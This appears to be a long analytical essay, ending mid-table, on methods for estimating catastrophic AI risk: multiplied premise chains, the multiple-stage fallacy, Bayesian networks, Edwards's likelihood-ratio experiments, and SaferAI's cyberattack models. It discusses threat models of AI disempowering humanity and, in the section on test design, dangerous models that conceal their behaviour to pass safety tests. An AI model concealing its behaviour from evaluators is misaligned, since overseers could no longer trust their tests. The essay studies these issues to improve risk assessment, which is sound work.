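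A fair comparison of the multiplied estimate with a direct one needs both figures from the same person. Kokotajlo's probabilities for the premises multiply to 44 percent, but he put the overall risk at 65 percent. Most other reviewers who gave probabilities for all six premises reported a total that matches their product after rounding, so there is no sign that they judged the overall risk separately. Good Judgment asked its superforecasters whether their direct estimates would differ significantly from their products, and in which direction. Carlsmith's post includes the question but no tally of the answers.

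### The multiple-stage fallacy

Kokotajlo worried that splitting the argument into six premises lowers the final estimate. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for his warnings about AI, had described this problem in 2016 and called it the multiple-stage fallacy. People list several stages on the way to an outcome, give each a probability, and multiply them to get a small number that reflects the method more than the likelihood of the outcome.

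His example was a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. Silver gave Trump at best a 50 percent chance at each, which implies an overall chance of at most 1 in 64, or about 2 percent. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's figures implied a 25 percent chance of passing the remaining two, but prediction markets gave Trump about 74 percent.

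Yudkowsky blames three mistakes for results like this. The most important is that people fail to condition on the earlier stages. They may know they should assume those stages have happened, but they rarely change their view of the world as much as they would if they had seen them happen.

A simple model shows how large this error can be. Suppose society is equally likely to handle AI badly or well, and each of six stages towards disaster has a probability of 0.8 if it handles AI badly and 0.2 if it handles AI well. Someone who ignores the earlier stages gives every stage 0.5 and arrives at 1 in 64, or 1.6 percent. The correct answer is the average of 0.8⁶ and 0.2⁶, which is 13 percent. After five stages have gone wrong, society is almost certainly handling AI badly, so the last stage deserves a probability of about 0.8.

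The next mistake is avoiding high probabilities. When Yudkowsky wrote, the market price implied roughly a 90 percent chance that Trump would win enough delegates and an 80 percent chance that he would then win at the convention. Those figures would have sounded overconfident without a market to back them. People who have learned to fear overconfidence may give 70 percent when 90 percent is correct, and they can repeat this error at each added stage.

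Small errors of this kind compound quickly. If the correct probability is 0.9 at each of six stages, the product is 0.53. Someone who understates every stage by a fifth, at 0.72, gets 0.14. Whatever the correct probabilities are, understating all six by a fifth cuts the product to 0.8⁶, or 26 percent, of its correct value. With three stages, the product falls to 51 percent. Overstating every stage by a fifth would triple a six-stage product, but that is impossible when the correct probabilities are 0.9, because probabilities can't exceed 1. Chains of likely events therefore leave more room for downward errors than upward ones.

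The remaining mistake Yudkowsky describes is leaving out other routes to the outcome. The product may then be a good estimate of the listed route's probability, but it is only a lower bound on the total probability of the outcome. Carlsmith acknowledges that this is true of his own chain. More careful conditioning would not correct the omission, because the missing probability comes from cases where at least one premise is false.

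#### Is it really a fallacy?

Multiplying the conditional probabilities of successive stages is mathematically valid because the chain rule is a theorem, but Yudkowsky recommends never using the method. He singled out programmer Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, the freezing of bodies for later revival, would work. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were conditional and that he had left out other routes to success because nobody had shown him a likely one. He also wanted to see more examples of the method in use, and whether it had helped, before anyone called it a fallacy.

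The Trump forecast is weak evidence for such a general rule. It is a single case, and Yudkowsky picked it after the outcome had become likely. The comparison with the market is also not quite fair. In August 2015 Silver would have had to average over all the ways Trump might pass four stages, whereas the traders had seen how he did it, so even a well-conditioned forecast could have been below 74 percent. But 50 percent for every stage, including the last two, is hard to defend, because a candidate who has passed four stages has shown unusual strength.

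*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes the opposite error, which can occur when people estimate the probabilities of many alternative routes to an outcome. If ten independent routes to disaster each have a probability of 1 percent, the chance that at least one leads to disaster is 9.6 percent. If people find 1 percent uncomfortably extreme and say 5 percent instead, the total becomes 40 percent. This fits with the experiments on support theory, in which people gave a category more probability after someone listed its parts. Someone can thus make an outcome look unlikely by listing many things it requires, or likely by listing many ways it could happen.

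### Soares's critique and survival as the chain

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety research group, applied the objection to Carlsmith's figures in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021). He argued that people who try to sound reasonably uncertain will give each stage a probability near 50 percent. A chain of n stages then comes out near 1 in 2ⁿ, which is 12.5 percent for three stages and 1.6 percent for six. Carlsmith had published versions with three and six premises. His 5 percent estimate is close to the geometric mean of those two values, and Soares suspected that much of it came from the argument's structure.

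Carlsmith had anticipated part of this criticism and written the shorter version to check whether the number of premises was affecting his answer. In that version, he assigns 65 percent to timelines, 35 percent to alignment difficulty without assuming strong incentives, and 20 percent to a single premise covering everything from deployment to catastrophe. The product is 4.6 percent, close to his original 5.1 percent, whereas under Soares's rule of thumb, halving the number of stages would raise the result eightfold. But the check is weak because Carlsmith deliberately made his probabilities consistent across the versions and was already used to thinking in terms of six premises.

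Soares tried both versions. His quick estimates for the three premises were 85, 95 and 95 percent, which multiply to 77 percent. For the six, he gave 85, 100, 90, 95, 95 and 100 percent, which multiply to 69 percent. He thought both results were too low, partly because he suspected that he had not fully escaped the fallacy. His two products differ by a factor of 1.1, and Kokotajlo's direct judgment was 1.5 times his product. Both gaps are much smaller than the fourfold reduction from understating each of six stages by a fifth. However, both men knew about the problem and were trying to avoid it, so other people may underestimate by more.

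Even a large correction for the fallacy would leave much of the gap between 5 and 77 percent. Soares and Carlsmith disagree about AI itself, especially about the step from high-impact failures to disempowerment. Soares doubts that many systems would be able to do a trillion dollars of damage but unable to kill everyone. If he is right, disempowerment is very likely once such damage has occurred, and Carlsmith's 40 percent is much too low. Carlsmith replied that he was already considering changing this figure to reflect a stronger correlation between the two premises.

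They also disagree about whether people would learn from a smaller disaster. Soares points out that Covid-19, which he calls a $10 trillion warning about pandemics, did not lead to a worldwide halt to research that makes viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith cites Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, much smaller accidents that provoked strong reactions against nuclear power.

Soares proposes writing a chain for the opposite outcome too. Carlsmith's report had included "positive" versions, in which humanity avoids this catastrophe if any one of the premises fails. Soares objects that these repeat the same calculation, because catastrophe still requires every stage to go wrong, while survival requires only one to go right. In his alternative, survival is the outcome that requires several things to happen together. In his example, humanity survives to 2070 only if it has at least 20 years to prepare,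 the technical problem turns out to be fairly easy, and researchers take it seriously and competently. Illustrative probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 percent, which Soares stresses are not his own estimates, give a 22.5 percent chance of survival and so a 77.5 percent chance of catastrophe.

Carlsmith found the exercise helpful but questioned whether survival requires all three conditions. Humanity might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, for example. If it had a 30 percent chance of surviving whenever at least one condition failed, the total chance of survival would be 0.225 + 0.775 × 0.3 = 0.46, about double Soares's illustrative figure. Like the catastrophe chain, the survival chain can therefore leave out some of the ways its outcome could happen.

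Carlsmith replies more broadly that some outcomes require many things to happen, and gives the example of being struck by lightning while a shark eats you, just after you win the lottery. Treating that as a single event would hide how unlikely it is. He thinks a good split should match the separate uncertainties in the problem, and that if one hidden factor, such as how competently society responds, links several premises, it should become a premise too. He also doubts that routes outside his premises account for more than half of the total risk.

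Very short arguments have the opposite weakness. Svarc's *Defending Alignment* discusses one with only two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Errors have little room to accumulate over two stages, but the second premise covers almost everything people disagree about. Carlsmith's figures for the five premises after timelines multiply to 7.9 percent. Someone who had not thought through those steps might easily give 50 percent for all five combined.

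### Models with more than one route

Unlike a chain, which can represent only one route to catastrophe, a network can include several routes and the factors they share. The Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) project, which published a summary report in 2022, mapped the main hypotheses in the debate about catastrophic AI risk and how they depend on one another. It grew out of an earlier diagram of the main disagreements in AI safety. The project's software can accept probability estimates, but the report's main contribution is the map. The report gives no overall risk figure to compare with Carlsmith's 5 percent.

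A Bayesian network posted on the Effective Altruism Forum gives a 1.7 percent risk of existential catastrophe from misaligned AI by 2070, give or take 1.25 percentage points, and a 6.5 percent risk by 2100. Its author drew most of the inputs from existing estimates by AI experts and forum contributors, and used simulation to carry the inputs' uncertainty through to the result.

The author illustrates the method with a simpler example. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that building AGI is feasible by some date, and an 80 percent chance that someone builds it if it is feasible. A two-step chain gives 24 percent. The author then adds incentives. There is a 60 percent chance that strong incentives exist, and if AGI is feasible, someone builds it with probability 0.9 when they do and 0.05 when they do not. The result is now

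0.3 × (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.05) = 0.168

or about 17 percent. The author concludes that the simpler chain overestimated the probability. But the structure did not cause the difference. The expression in brackets equals 0.56, so the new inputs imply a 56 percent chance that someone builds a feasible AGI, where the chain had assumed 80 percent. A chain with 0.56 in it would give the same 17 percent. In this example, adding the incentives helped because it made someone reconsider the 80 percent.

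A network is more useful when a factor affects several stages. In the forum example, incentives affect both whether people build AGI and whether they deploy it. If someone builds it, the probability of strong incentives rises from 0.6 to 0.54/0.56, or 0.96, which makes deployment more likely. The software makes this update automatically, whereas someone filling in a chain has to imagine it. The automatic update addresses Yudkowsky's main complaint, provided the model includes the shared factor and the probabilities attached to it are reasonable.

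The network includes additional routes and shared causes but gives a lower estimate than Carlsmith's, probably mostly because of timelines. If AGI exists by 2070, the network gives a 5.3 percent chance of catastrophe by that date. Carlsmith's original figures give 7.9 percent if the systems he describes are feasible by then. Although the definitions are not identical, these conditional estimates are fairly close.

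### Whether the parts explain the disagreement

If people disagree about AI risk because they expect different things to happen in the next few years, finding the right questions should help to settle the disagreement. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes a Forecasting Research Institute study that looked for such questions, known as cruxes, with 22 domain experts and generalist forecasters. The concerned group gave a 20 percent chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the sceptical group gave 0.12 percent. The two groups worked together to find the questions resolving by 2030 that they expected to change their minds the most. One of the leading cruxes was expected to narrow the gap, but neither group moved substantially towards the other during the study.

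In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested a more systematic way to find cruxes. A conditional tree is a simplified Bayesian network. Each branching point is an event that may or may not happen, and each branch leads to a revised probability of the final outcome, here human extinction caused by AI before 2100. In interviews lasting about an hour, 21 experts and three superforecasters named events that would shift their estimates. The researchers turned these into 75 questions with definite answers, then asked forecasters how likely each event was and how likely extinction would be if it happened.

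Each premise in Carlsmith's chain is a step that the argument needs, whereas an event in these conditional trees can be just a warning sign, and extinction remains possible without it. Each branch of a tree ends in a direct judgment that covers every route to disaster, so nobody has to identify them all.

McCaslin and colleagues scored each question by its value of information, which measures how much a person expects the answer to change their forecast. A question about an event that would change the forecast drastically still scores low if the event is very unlikely. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from forecasting websites.

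On average, the superforecasters expected even their best question to resolve only 6.3 percent of their uncertainty about extinction. That question was about AI causing large numbers of deaths and the response proving ineffective. They expected the next best question to resolve 3.6 percent, and the best of the popular questions 0.3 percent.

One reason is mathematical. If U is extinction and C is the warning event, the law of total probability requires that

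P(U|C) ≤ P(U) / P(C)

An event can raise a forecaster's estimate of a risk tenfold only if the forecaster gave that event a probability of at most 10 percent. Any event that would greatly alarm a sceptic must therefore be one the sceptic considers unlikely.

The highest-ranked question for 2030 in both groups was whether AI systems would shut a substantial number of people out of things like their bank accounts, elections or the internet. The superforecasters' average estimate of extinction risk was 0.25 percent, and they said such an event would multiply their estimates by 13.4 on average. The experts' average was 16.8 percent, and they would multiply theirs by 1.9. Applying these factors to the averages gives about 3.4 percent for the superforecasters and 32 percent for the experts. The groups would then be closer in ratio, since the experts' figure would be about ten times the superforecasters'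 instead of 67 times, but further apart in percentage points, with the gap growing from about 17 to 29.

Only seven or eight superforecasters and four to six experts answered each question, and the 2030 question ranked high partly because of one person's strong opinion. All the experts were worried about AI and all the superforecasters were sceptical, so the study cannot separate the effects of expertise from those of prior opinion. Still, the two groups seemed to look for different kinds of evidence. The superforecasters cared most about concrete harms, while the experts also gave weight to whether AI systems were aligned with human intentions.

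Shared questions may also miss what people disagree about. *All forecasting is conditional forecasting* argues that people who disagree often see the world differently and would therefore divide the problem differently. Answers to a common list of questions can show how much each side would change its view after a given event, but the list may omit the consideration that matters most to one person.

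## Experiments in which people weigh the evidence and a formula combines it

Yudkowsky's main complaint about chains was that people change their minds too little when they assume the earlier stages have happened. In the 1960s, psychologists measured a similar failing in people who received evidence one piece at a time. Ward Edwards, a psychologist at the University of Michigan, called it conservatism and designed a system to get around it. People would judge what each piece of evidence meant, and a computer would combine their judgments. The US Air Force funded the tests.

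### How far people move

*Nonconservative Probabilistic Information Processing Systems* (Edwards, 1966) describes a demonstration with poker chips. Participants knew that some bags held 60 percent blue chips and 40 percent red, and the others the reverse. The experimenter picked a bag at random and drew chips from it, putting each one back. After every draw, participants estimated the probability that the bag was mostly blue.

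A blue chip is 1.5 times as likely to come from a mostly blue bag as from a mostly red one, and a red chip cancels a blue one. When 25 more blue chips than red have been drawn, the odds that the bag is mostly blue are 1.5²⁵ to 1, or about 25,000 to 1. Participants gave probabilities of 0.80 to 0.90 in that case, which are odds of only between 4 to 1 and 9 to 1.

Researchers describe this shortfall with an accuracy ratio, c:

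posterior odds = prior odds × Lᶜ

Here L is the combined likelihood ratio of all the evidence so far. Someone who follows Bayes's theorem has c = 1, and a conservative person has c below 1. In experiments with bags split 70 to 30, c was typically between 0.2 and 0.6. If the evidence justifies moving from even odds to 100 to 1, a person with c = 0.5 moves to 10 to 1, and a person with c = 0.2 moves to 2.5 to 1. In other words, people need two to five observations to change their opinion as much as one observation should, according to *Conservatism in human information processing* (Edwards, 2013; first published in 1968).

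A formula should help a great deal with conservatism if people judge each piece of evidence correctly but combine the pieces badly. Edwards thought that bad combination was probably the main cause. A formula can't correct misjudgments of the individual pieces, because it takes those judgments as its inputs.

Du Charme (1969), in *A Response Bias Explanation of Conservative Human Inference*, proposed instead that people are reluctant to state extreme odds. His participants judged which of two sources had produced a series of observations. They revised their odds correctly between about 1 to 10 and 10 to 1, but too little beyond that range. When he started them at different odds, the range in which they revised correctly shifted with the starting odds. A formula would help here too, because people would judge only single pieces of evidence, most of them weak, and would not have to state the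 extreme combined odds.

### A likelihood ratio for every report

Edwards called his design a probabilistic information processing system, or PIP. For each new report, a judge estimates a likelihood ratio comparing two hypotheses. The computer multiplies the current odds by this ratio and uses the result as the starting odds for the next report.

Suppose the odds are 5 to 1 in favour of peace, so the odds of war are 1 to 5. Four reports come in, and the judge gives them likelihood ratios of 2, 1.5, 1 and 0.8 in favour of war. The new odds of war are

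1/5 × 2 × 1.5 × 1 × 0.8 = 0.48

which is a probability of 0.48/1.48, or 0.32. The report with a ratio of 1 has no effect, and the order of the reports makes no difference. Like the red team that only reran another team's attacks, a report that repeats an earlier one should get a ratio of 1.

PIP helps most when each report is weak evidence on its own. Ten reports with a likelihood ratio of 1.4 each multiply to 29, which turns odds of 1 to 5 into almost 6 to 1 in favour of war. A judge who dismissed each report as negligible would stay at 1 to 5.

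The team had first planned to ask for P(D|H), the probability of each report, or datum, given each hypothesis. Six of the experimenters tried to estimate this for all 777 reports written for the main experiment and found that they couldn't, because irrelevant details affected the probabilities. One imaginary report described a cake at a diplomatic reception, decorated with a flag surrounded by candied flowers. If the report had specified candied edelweiss, it would have been less probable under every hypothesis, although the kind of flower has nothing to do with war.

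The likelihood ratio avoids this problem. Suppose the cake with flowers has a probability of 0.001 if war is coming and 0.002 if it is not, and one candied flower in ten is edelweiss in either case. The more detailed report then has probabilities of 0.0001 and 0.0002, but the ratio is still one half. The same applies to the output of an AI model under test. The probability of any exact page of text is tiny and depends mostly on its wording, so it makes more sense for a reviewer to estimate how many times more often a dangerous model would produce text of that kind than a safe one would.

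### Thirty-four students watch for war

Edwards and his team set their main experiment in an imaginary 1975 and wrote a 50-page history of it, in which Europe had formed a loose confederation and China had defeated Russia in a border war. The participants acted as analysts for the US Joint Chiefs of Staff and considered six hypotheses about the next 30 days. Four were specific attacks, such as China attacking Japan, one was any other major conflict, and the last was continued peace.

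The evidence came from early-warning radar, spy satellites and an intelligence service. In a typical report, agents who had studied parachute factories and military boot shops estimated that Soviet paratroop units had grown by about 20 percent in eight months. The team arranged the reports into 18 scenarios of 60 reports each. They kept the reports in each scenario largely unrelated so that the multiplication would be valid, and they made sure that no single report was conclusive.

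Seventy-five students began about ten hours of training in the politics and technology of this world. The team then set a difficult two-hour exam, kept the 36 best performers, and gave them about six more hours of training on the system they would use. Two later left the PIP group, which brought the total to 34.

Every participant made five judgments after each report, comparing each kind of war with peace, and every scenario began at 5 to 1 in favour of peace. The four groups differed in what they estimated:

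- The *PIP group* gave a likelihood ratio for each report, and the computer did the rest.
- The *odds group* (POP in Edwards's report) gave the current odds, moving a set of levers up or down as reports came in.
- The *probability group* (PUP) gave the current probability of war.
- The *insurance group* (PEP) named a fair price for a policy that would pay 100 if the war in question broke out. Edwards intended this to resemble existing practice, in which a commander looks at the data and decides what to do.

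All four groups largely agreed about which wars the evidence favoured. The correlation between PIP's final odds and those of each other group was at least 0.85. But PIP's odds moved much further. Edwards plotted each group's final odds against PIP's on logarithmic scales and fitted a straight line. The odds group's line had a slope of 0.422, so evidence that multiplied PIP's odds by 10 multiplied the odds group's by about 2.6 (10 to the power 0.422). Dividing 1 by a group's slope shows how much more strongly PIP responded than that group.

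| Group | Slope against PIP | PIP's response relative to the group's | Odds of war when PIP's are 99 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odds | 0.422 | 2.4 times | 4.0 to 1 |
| Probability | 0.388 | 2.6 times | 4.6 to 1 |
| Insurance | 0.273 | 3.7 times | 1.9 to 1 |

Edwards summarizes these results inconsistently, describing PIP variously as four times as efficient as the insurance system, five times as efficient, and close to 400 percent more efficient. The slopes support 3.7 times, or 266 percent more. Even that somewhat overstates PIP's advantage, because random scatter flattens a fitted line. The groups can also be compared by how widely their final odds were spread on the logarithmic scale. PIP's spread was 2.1 times the odds group's, 2.3 times the probability group's and 3.1 times the insurance group's.

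The odds in the last column are also less reliable than they look, because Edwards calculated them from the fitted lines. His graphs stop at 10 to 1 in favour of war, so 99 to 1 is an extrapolation. The comparison nevertheless became the headline result. *Probabilistic information processing systems* (Edwards, Phillips and colleagues, 1968), the journal version of the experiment, reports 4.5 to 1 for the next best system.

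The probability group ends up above the odds group in that column, despite its flatter line, because the groups also differed in how much they leaned towards peace or war. When the evidence left the odds group at its starting point of 5 to 1 for peace, PIP was at 12.4 to 1 for peace. When the probability group was at 5 to 1, PIP was at 32.8 to 1. The PIP judges leaned towards peace compared with the others, and their stronger response to evidence of war first had to offset that lean.

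PIP's advantage came from a small number of moderately informative reports. In every group, at least 90 percent of the judgments implied a likelihood ratio close to 1. But out of 5,400 judgments per person, the PIP judges gave a ratio of at least 2 in either direction about 105 times on average, compared with 10 to 16 times in the other groups.

The odds group offers the fairest comparison for judging how much of PIP's lead is due to the formula, because it used the same computer, levers and logarithmic scales as the PIP group. The other two groups wrote their answers on paper and had no display. The insurance group had the same task as the probability group in different words, since a fair price for its policy is 100 times the probability of war. Yet its odds moved only about two thirds as far as the probability group's. Part of PIP's lead over the insurance group therefore comes from the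 insurance question and is not evidence in favour of multiplying likelihood ratios.

### More certainty without a correct answer

None of this shows that PIP was more accurate. The wars were fictional and no agreed model linked them to the reports, so nobody could say what the final odds should have been. Edwards admits that "it is impossible to tell which group is most nearly unbiased".

He could have counted how often each group favoured the war that the scenario's writers had in mind, but he had a good argument against scoring systems that way. Suppose someone draws six chips from a bag that is 70 percent red, and by bad luck five of them are blue. One person puts the probability that the bag is mostly red at 0.45, and another puts it at 0.05. The first person would score better against the truth, but the second has used the evidence better, because 0.05 is closer to the 0.03 that Bayes's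 theorem gives.

Edwards preferred to compare systems that agree about which way the evidence points, and to rate highest the one that reaches a conclusion from the least information, provided it changes direction just as easily when the evidence does. This standard rewards overconfidence. A system that squared every likelihood ratio would count as twice as efficient, even though squaring adds no information. Edwards's case for treating the stronger response as an improvement rests on the chip experiments, where the correct answer is known and people fall short of it. Those experiments make it plausible that the other three groups were too cautious, but they do not show that the PIP judges responded to the evidence by the right amount.

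Earlier comparisons mostly favoured PIP. In a simulated bombing campaign, participants had to work out the intended target from where the bombs fell. PIP reached a high probability for the correct target sooner than people who judged the targets' probabilities directly. When the researchers made the bombing model more complicated, PIP did slightly worse than direct judgment, apparently because participants had a simpler model in mind than the researchers did.

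#### Letter pairs with known frequencies

A smaller study by Lawrence Phillips, which Edwards includes in his report, supplied the missing standard. Six editors from the University of Michigan's student newspaper completed the study. A computer counted how often each of 30 letter pairs began and ended words in each editor's editorials, which gave a true likelihood ratio for every pair. TH, for instance, was about 12 times as common at the beginning of words as at the end.

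In one task, the editors estimated these ratios directly, and Phillips multiplied them by computer, as in PIP. In the other, they imagined that someone had put all the word beginnings in one bag and all the word endings in another, picked a bag at random, and drawn ten letter pairs from it. After each draw, they stated the odds themselves.

The editors were extremely conservative when they stated the odds themselves. Their final odds were about a twentieth of the correct odds for sequences drawn from the beginnings bag, and less than a thousandth for sequences from the endings bag. The editors said they watched for TH and HE as the important clues. Judging by their answers, they treated most other pairs as almost uninformative, and so ignored how much many weak clues add up to. With ordinary poker chips, the same editors had been close to correct on average.

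The editors' likelihood ratios were only moderately good. On a logarithmic scale, their correlation with the true ratios averaged 0.50 on the first attempt and 0.60 on the second. Five of the six editors usually understated how informative the pairs were. They also leaned towards "beginning" as a group. On the second attempt, they gave a pair with no evidential value a ratio between 1.00 and 1.72, depending on the editor.

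A lean of that size is easy to overlook in a single judgment, but multiplying the judgments together compounds it. Over ten draws, a lean of 1.72 shifts the odds by a factor of 1.72¹⁰, or about 227. The effect was visible in Phillips's four sets of PIP results, which came from two attempts at the ratios and two kinds of sequence. In one set, the median odds favored the wrong bag, and in another they were too extreme.

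After Phillips removed the lean, the PIP odds fell between the editors' own odds and the correct ones. This suggests that combining the evidence by formula corrects part of people's conservatism, and that another part comes from misjudging individual pieces of evidence. In his summary, Edwards calls PIP far superior to direct odds in this study, which fits the corrected results much better than the raw ones. Phillips could measure the lean only because he knew the true ratios, which someone using PIP on a real threat would not know.

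### Judges who can see the total

Edwards worried that judges who saw the system's current conclusion would adjust their likelihood ratios until it looked right, so that the ratios only reproduced their direct judgments. To test this, he brought back 11 of the 34 participants and trained them all to give likelihood ratios. Six could see the system's conclusion change as they moved their levers. The other five saw only what the current report implied on its own. Both groups worked through nine scenarios, most of which the team had rewritten to point more clearly to one hypothesis.

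The two groups again agreed about the direction of the evidence, with a correlation of 0.907. But the slope was 0.647, so the judges who saw the total moved the odds only about two thirds as far, on a logarithmic scale, as those who did not. That puts them between the original PIP group and the odds group, as one would expect if they were partly adjusting their answers to reach a total they found believable.

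With only 11 participants, one unusual person could greatly affect the result. One judge in the group that saw the total gave 113 likelihood ratios stronger than 2.5 in either direction, while nobody else in that group gave more than 16. His answers on a practice scenario had also changed almost completely since the first experiment. Without him, the gap would have been wider. The study had no correct answers, so it shows that the display changed the judgments but not which set was better. There is still a good reason to hide the total, because judges who see it may set their ratios to produce the conclusion they already hold. If so, the calculation adds nothing to a direct judgment.

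People who estimate AI risk can usually see the overall figure their judgments produce, as Carlsmith could when he made his two versions agree. An expert who fills in a spreadsheet with the overall risk at the bottom can steer towards a familiar figure without meaning to. A facilitator can prevent this by collecting each judgment separately and multiplying them where the expert can't see the result, though an expert who gives only a few probabilities can easily do the multiplication themselves.

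### Formulas against experts

By the time Edwards built PIP, psychologists had been arguing for years about whether a clinician or a formula should use a patient's test scores and history to predict what will happen to the patient. According to Edwards, Paul Meehl found 20 relevant studies for his 1954 book on the subject, and in all but one the formula did at least as well as the clinician.

Jack Sawyer treated collecting information and combining it as separate parts of a clinician's work. Across 40 studies, he found that formulas generally combined information better than clinicians did. He suggested that clinicians might contribute more as sensitive measuring instruments, which is the role Edwards gave the judges in PIP. PIP is a mechanical method by Grove and Meehl's definition.

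In 2000, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, by Grove, Zald and colleagues, pooled many more comparisons from studies of human health and behaviour. Formulas were about 10 percent more accurate on average, but they substantially outperformed the experts in only 33 to 47 percent of the studies, depending on the analysis.

The difference was larger in hiring. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) pooled 25 samples of workers and students. In each sample, experts and a formula predicted the same outcome, and the formula used no information that the experts lacked. The table gives the average correlation between the predictions and the actual outcomes, where 1 is perfect and 0 is useless.

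| Outcome | Formula | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Career advancement | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Academic grades | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic results | 0.47 | 0.46 |

For job performance, the formula's correlation is more than 50 percent higher than the experts'. Squaring the correlations shows that the formula accounts for 19 percent of the variation and the experts for 8 percent. The formula's correlation was higher in 24 of the 25 samples. The exception was a sample of 38 students, where the correlation was 0.74 for faculty ratings and 0.54 for the formula.

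Some of the formulas had an unfair advantage because researchers had chosen the weights to fit the people in the sample. Kuncel and colleagues corrected for this, and the strictest correction eliminated the formulas' lead for two of the five outcomes.

Experts predict less accurately than formulas mainly because they are inconsistent. They give an interview a lot of weight for one candidate and very little for the next, and these changes seldom improve the prediction. Kuncel and colleagues cite earlier research showing that a formula that imitates an expert's average weights usually predicts better than the expert, even though it contains only the expert's own opinions, applied the same way each time.

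The weights often matter little. The psychologist Robyn Dawes argued in 1979 that formulas that add up scores remain accurate even when the weights are wrong, as long as each weight has the correct sign. Suppose two test scores are on the same scale and have a correlation of 0.5. If one formula weights them equally and another counts the first score twice, their totals have a correlation of 0.98, so they rank people almost identically.

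The hiring studies support this. In eight of the samples that Kuncel and colleagues collected, the formula gave every score equal weight, so nobody had tuned it to fit the outcomes. It beat the experts in all eight, with correlations 0.07 to 0.17 higher. The eight samples are not fully independent, because some cover the same workers with different outcomes, but they are good evidence that a simple, consistent rule can beat an expert who considers each case individually.

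### From job candidates to AI models

An AI company that assesses one model after another faces a problem similar to a hiring committee's. It has scores from many tests and has to decide which models need the most scrutiny. A rule chosen in advance would give the same result the same weight each time, even for a model the company is eager to release. Equal weights are appealing because setting them requires no data on past catastrophes. But researchers knew which hiring tests to include, and whether a high score was a good or bad sign, because they had seen thousands of people succeed or fail at work, and there is no comparable record of AI systems causing catastrophes.

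A risk estimate also has to be about the right size, which a correlation doesn't measure. A formula that predicted half of each candidate's true job performance would still rank the candidates perfectly and have a correlation of 1. Ranking is usually enough for hiring, but an AI risk estimate of 1 in 100 can lead to a different decision from an estimate of 1 in 10,000, even if the methods that produced them rank every model in the same order. The groups in Edwards's main experiment disagreed in this way, with odds that were highly correlated but far apart.

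The robustness of equal weights also does not extend to multiplied probabilities, where small errors compound, as they do in a long chain of premises. Errors compound in the same way when likelihood ratios are multiplied, and the letter-pair study shows that a consistent bias can do more harm than random mistakes, which partly cancel. If a reviewer finds each of 20 test results 10 percent more reassuring than it should be, the final odds of danger will be too low by a factor of 1.1²⁰, or about 6.7.

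Some likelihood ratios are difficult to estimate because the hypothesis is too broad. Edwards had this problem with the hypothesis "some other major conflict". The probability of a report given that hypothesis depends on which other conflicts are likely, and his team needed a long time to explain this to participants. "This model is dangerous" is also a broad hypothesis. Suppose a safety test catches 90 percent of dangerous models that are careless, but only 10 percent of those that conceal their behaviour. Safe models pass the test 95 percent of the time.

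If dangerous models are equally likely to be careless or concealing, half of them pass. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 0.50/0.95, or 0.53, and cuts the odds of danger roughly in half. If nine in ten dangerous models are careless, 18 percent pass, and the ratio is 0.19, which cuts the odds to about a fifth. A reviewer therefore can't choose a ratio without assuming, explicitly or not, how likely a dangerous model is to be careless or concealing. It would be clearer to treat careless and concealing models as separate hypotheses and estimate a ratio for each against the hypothesis that the model is safe.

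Edwards preferred counted frequencies to personal estimates where counts were available, and he expected to find them more often in medicine than in military intelligence. AI tests fall somewhere between the two. A laboratory can train some models to misbehave, run a test on them and on ordinary models, and count how many of each pass. It can also ask its reviewers to estimate the ratios beforehand and use the counts to measure their bias, as Phillips did with the editors. The counts are useful for judging real models only to the extent that the deliberately flawed ones resemble them. A model that has learned to conceal its behaviour without anyone intending it may pass tests that catch every model the laboratory trained to misbehave.

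## Bayesian networks for the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks

Edwards's PIP judges supplied only likelihood ratios. Estimating the damage from AI-assisted cyberattacks takes a wider mix of component judgments: how many attackers there are, how often each one attacks, how likely each stage of an attack is to succeed, and what a success costs the victim. SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, set out a way to collect and combine these judgments in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. Murray and colleagues used it to build nine models of cyberattacks, all with the same overall structure:

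expected damage per year = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

The number of attackers and the number of attempts are separate because AI could affect them differently. It might draw in people who could not attack before, or it might let existing attackers work faster.

Although a spreadsheet could do this multiplication, SaferAI uses a Bayesian network so that a benchmark score, which measures what an AI system can do, can help estimate each factor, and so that the total reflects the uncertainty in each judgment.

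### Choosing the scenarios

SaferAI's scheme sorts cyberattacks by attacker, target and method, which gives 560 combinations. Murray and colleagues kept combinations that were realistic, common in the historical record and likely to benefit from AI, and dropped near-duplicates. They graded attackers on a scale from OC1 to OC5, where OC stands for operational capacity.

| Attackers | Scenarios |
|---|---|
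| OC1: an amateur with up to $1,000 | Phishing to redirect invoice payments |
| OC2: one to three people with about $10,000 | Data theft with bought passwords; phishing for logins to sell |
| OC3: about ten professionals with about $1 million | Flooding a service with traffic; ransomware against a small firm; ransomware against a large firm |
| OC4: leading state-level hacking institutions | Sabotage of a small power utility; sabotage of a large one |
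| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | Espionage |

The ransomware and sabotage scenarios come in pairs to test whether AI lets the same attackers take on larger victims. The results showed no clear sign of this for ransomware and were mixed for sabotage.

This selection favours attacks that already happen. If amateurs never attack uranium plants today, the baseline number of attackers is zero, and no percentage increase can raise it. Someone would have to estimate an absolute number without historical data, which Murray and colleagues regard as a different modelling problem.

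### A baseline without AI

Each model starts from a baseline in which AI gives attackers no useful help. The worked example covers ransomware attacks on firms with 75 to 250 employees. The attackers break in through a flaw in a public-facing web application, copy the firm's data and encrypt its files. They then demand money to unlock the files and to keep the data private.

| Stage | Most likely probability of success | 5th to 95th percentile |
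|---|---|---|
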